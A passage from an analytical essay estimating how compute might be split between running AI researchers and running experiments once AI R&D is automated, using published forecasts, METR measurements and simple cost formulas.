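The best inference share would then be between 10% and 44%. This range is an average over the 900-fold increase, so the best share would be lower if extra labour helps less when labour is already plentiful. The range also comes from only five people, whom the interviewers found through their own professional networks.

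Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. Three of them thought that compute could hold back automation even after AI became capable of the work. They suggested that if the AI systems doing the research needed a lot of compute, companies might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models.

### Revisions in 2026

In the biggest revision of 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive earlier, in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. An earlier date doesn't imply a particular split between inference and experiment compute. The forecasting model the group uses gives training, experiments and automated coding fixed percentages of compute,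 and does not calculate the best division.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

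METR's result is some evidence against the most pessimistic views in the interviews, because AI labour should not have helped this much if a shortage of experiments already held research back severely. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

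$$L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$$

In this formula, L is research labour, E is compute for research and development, and the gain from one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/E)<sup>0.55</sup>. When AI doubles the labour, that gain rises by 46%, and it returns to its old level only once compute has also doubled. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to expand experiments in proportion to AI labour. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

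The extra chips could come from those used to serve customers or for final training runs, so experiments could grow without reducing the compute that runs the AI researchers. The inference share would then depend on how much compute the extra labour required.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tracks a related ratio, that of research labour to compute. If L is the number of human researchers and f is the fraction of research that AI can do, effective labour in the model is L/(1 − f), so going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies labour by ten. If automation is fast, labour grows faster than compute, but compute grows faster once both are adjusted for diminishing returns. Which becomes scarcer in this model therefore depends on how much an additional parallel researcher contributes.

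### What an extrapolation has to assume

Anyone who uses today's ratio as a forecast makes assumptions about four quantities. Let k be the factor by which the number of tokens per experiment changes, and p the factor for the price of a token. Let g be the factor for the amount of computation in an experiment, and h the factor for the price of computation. The future ratio of inference cost to experiment cost is then

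$$\frac{R'}{E'} = \frac{R}{E} \times \frac{k\,p}{g\,h}$$

The ratio between inference and experiment costs doesn't depend on the number of experiments. It stays the same if experiments keep their size (g = 1), agents use the same number of tokens per experiment (k = 1), and token and compute prices change by the same factor (p = h). Even then, today's ratio predicts how a developer will choose to split spending only if someone chose that ratio freely.

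The table starts from an inference share of 20%, the middle of METR's range, and changes one or two of these quantities.

| Change | New inference share |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Eight random seeds per experiment instead of one | 3% |
| Tokens 13 times cheaper relative to computation | 2% |
| Experiments 100 times larger | 0.2% |
| Half as many experiments for the same tokens | 33% |
| Ten times as many tokens per experiment | 71% |
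| Experiments one-tenth the size | 71% |
| Experiments 100 times larger, with 100 times as many tokens each | 20% |

These are arithmetic examples, not predictions, but every change except the 100-fold ones is within the range of differences between existing systems. For instance, Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 differed 29-fold in tokens per GPU-hour on the same task.

### Small experiments and frontier research

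The speedrun's short training runs are partly representative of research on leading models, which also includes many small experiments. The researchers Forethought interviewed described small experiments as standard practice and said that writing the code for them usually takes longer than running them. Agents that write code quickly could make such experiments far more common.

Each experiment affects the overall split in proportion to its cost, so a few large experiments can outweigh many small ones. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 small experiments, each with $1 of tokens and $4 of GPU time, and ten large ones, each with $100 of tokens and $10,000 of GPU time. Inference is 20% of the cost of each small experiment but only 1.9% of the cost of the whole programme, even though 99% of the experiments are small.

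Developers could avoid large experiments if small ones predicted the results of large ones. One of Forethought's interviewees doubted that small experiments always would, because training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* made a similar objection about tool use and reasoning, which very small models may be too weak to learn.

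Another commenter in that discussion suggests that a company with abundant AI labour could aim for a smaller final model, perhaps planning a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a thousandth of the compute it could have used. The commenter estimates that the loss would be equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which much faster research at the smaller scale might recover. Experiments would stay cheap and the inference share high, but a company in a close race may not want to give up that much training compute, even temporarily.

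*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs. The answer probably varies by subject. Small-scale work on optimisers has transferred well, as Muon's adoption in much larger models shows. In research on reasoning and long tasks, there is nothing to measure until the model is capable, so today's cheap experiments are a poorer guide.

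### Whether anyone chose the measured split

Most published ratios, including InferenceBench's 33–97%, reflect limits that people set in advance. Even METR's shared budget for tokens and GPU time came with 32 GPUs that were always available.

Developers also have limits, including deadlines and a fixed stock of chips, but they can choose how to use those chips. If a developer's AI researchers are waiting for results, the developer can run fewer of them and use the chips for experiments, whereas an InferenceBench agent can't exchange tokens for a second GPU.

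A company's present split between salaries and compute may be a poor guide to its split after automation, even though the company chose it. Greenblatt and Lifland consider the possibility that NormalCorp is already in balance, gaining as much from another dollar of salaries as from another dollar of compute. Automation would upset that balance by adding AI labour, and the excess might be of little use without more experiments. They compare this to growing wheat, where 100 times less water ruins the harvest but 100 times more barely improves it.

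Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the compute used for AI research has already grown by more than seven orders of magnitude in about 12 years without becoming useless. Critics reply that the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow with it. Even if Greenblatt and Lifland are right about the speed of progress, the split a company chose when labour meant paying expensive people is weak evidence of the split it would choose when labour means paying for tokens. NormalCorp has 2,500 H100s per researcher, while AutomatedCorp has at most 0.8 per human-speed equivalent after setting aside the chips that run them.

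Outside pressure could also change the choice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee the agents. Anthropic expects its own numbers would shift if companies coordinated to slow frontier development. For example, a limit on experiment compute would free chips for inference regardless of the developer's preference.

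### How much agents think per experiment

Longer reasoning and large teams of agents that check each other's plans would both raise the inference share. AlphaLab's early study of the data and ShinkaEvolve's filter for near-copies are small examples of using tokens to get more from experiments. If an experiment costs thousands of dollars, spending another $100 on deciding whether to run it is easy to justify.

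The gain from more thought has limits. One of Forethought's interviewees argued that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose experiments, and that competent researchers are already fairly close to that limit. Another warned that adding researchers can slow a project because they create work for one another. AI agents may coordinate better than people, but no one has yet shown this for teams of hundreds of thousands.

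Greenblatt and Lifland's own figures show how much these limits matter. Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute would put the best inference share at 55%, far above one-fifth, if inference bought labour at a constant rate. But in the thought experiment, going from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers is worth only as much as raising their number to the power 0.3. If extra inference only buys more copies, labour's exponent falls to 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165, and the best share is

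$$\frac{0.165}{0.165 + 0.45} \approx 27\%$$

If the penalty for working in parallel were milder, with an exponent of 0.7, the best share for inference would rise to 46%. It would also be higher if spending on inference could make researchers faster or better as well as more numerous. A developer's best split therefore depends partly on whether long reasoning keeps improving research ideas, which the published cost figures can't show.

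Dean's forecast implies that AI researchers will generate about 30% fewer tokens per unit of experiment compute in late 2027 than in early 2027. Over that period, the number of AI researchers doubles to 600,000 and each becomes almost twice as fast, so together they generate 3.7 times as many tokens, while experiment compute grows 5.4-fold. However, Dean also expects the AI researchers to be far more capable by then, so each token might be more useful.

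Better judgement doesn't necessarily reduce spending on experiments. An agent that learns twice as much from each run could learn the same amount from half as many runs, but each extra run would also be more valuable, which is a reason to pay for more. Whether spending falls or rises depends, again, on the elasticity.

### Whether token and experiment costs change in step

Tokens could become cheaper faster than training experiments. Dean expects the most capable research model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, while its abilities improve. The company would also design its own chip for running models, with the arithmetic capacity of 100 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 200. The extra bandwidth would make tokens cheaper because bandwidth usually limits how fast a model can generate text.

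Better algorithms make experiments cheaper too. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, a model about as capable as GPT-4 takes only 15,000 H100-hours to train, which would cost $37,500 at $2.50 an hour. If researchers kept repeating experiments at that level of capability, the costs of inference and experiments might fall together.

Researchers tend to use such savings to train better models, so the cost of an experiment may not fall. Inference costs may not fall either, because a developer will want its newest model to do the research, even when an older one costs a fraction as much. The relevant comparison is between the cost of running the newest model and the cost of experiments on models a useful fraction of its size.

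If experiments stay at the same fraction of full size as models grow, their cost rises faster than the cost of generating a token. The cost of a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, while the cost of training is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, and developers usually increase both. If a new model has ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data, a token costs ten times as much and a training run costs 100 times as much. With the same number of tokens per experiment, inference would fall from 20% of the total cost to 2.4%. Agents would have to use ten times as many tokens per experiment to keep it at 20%.
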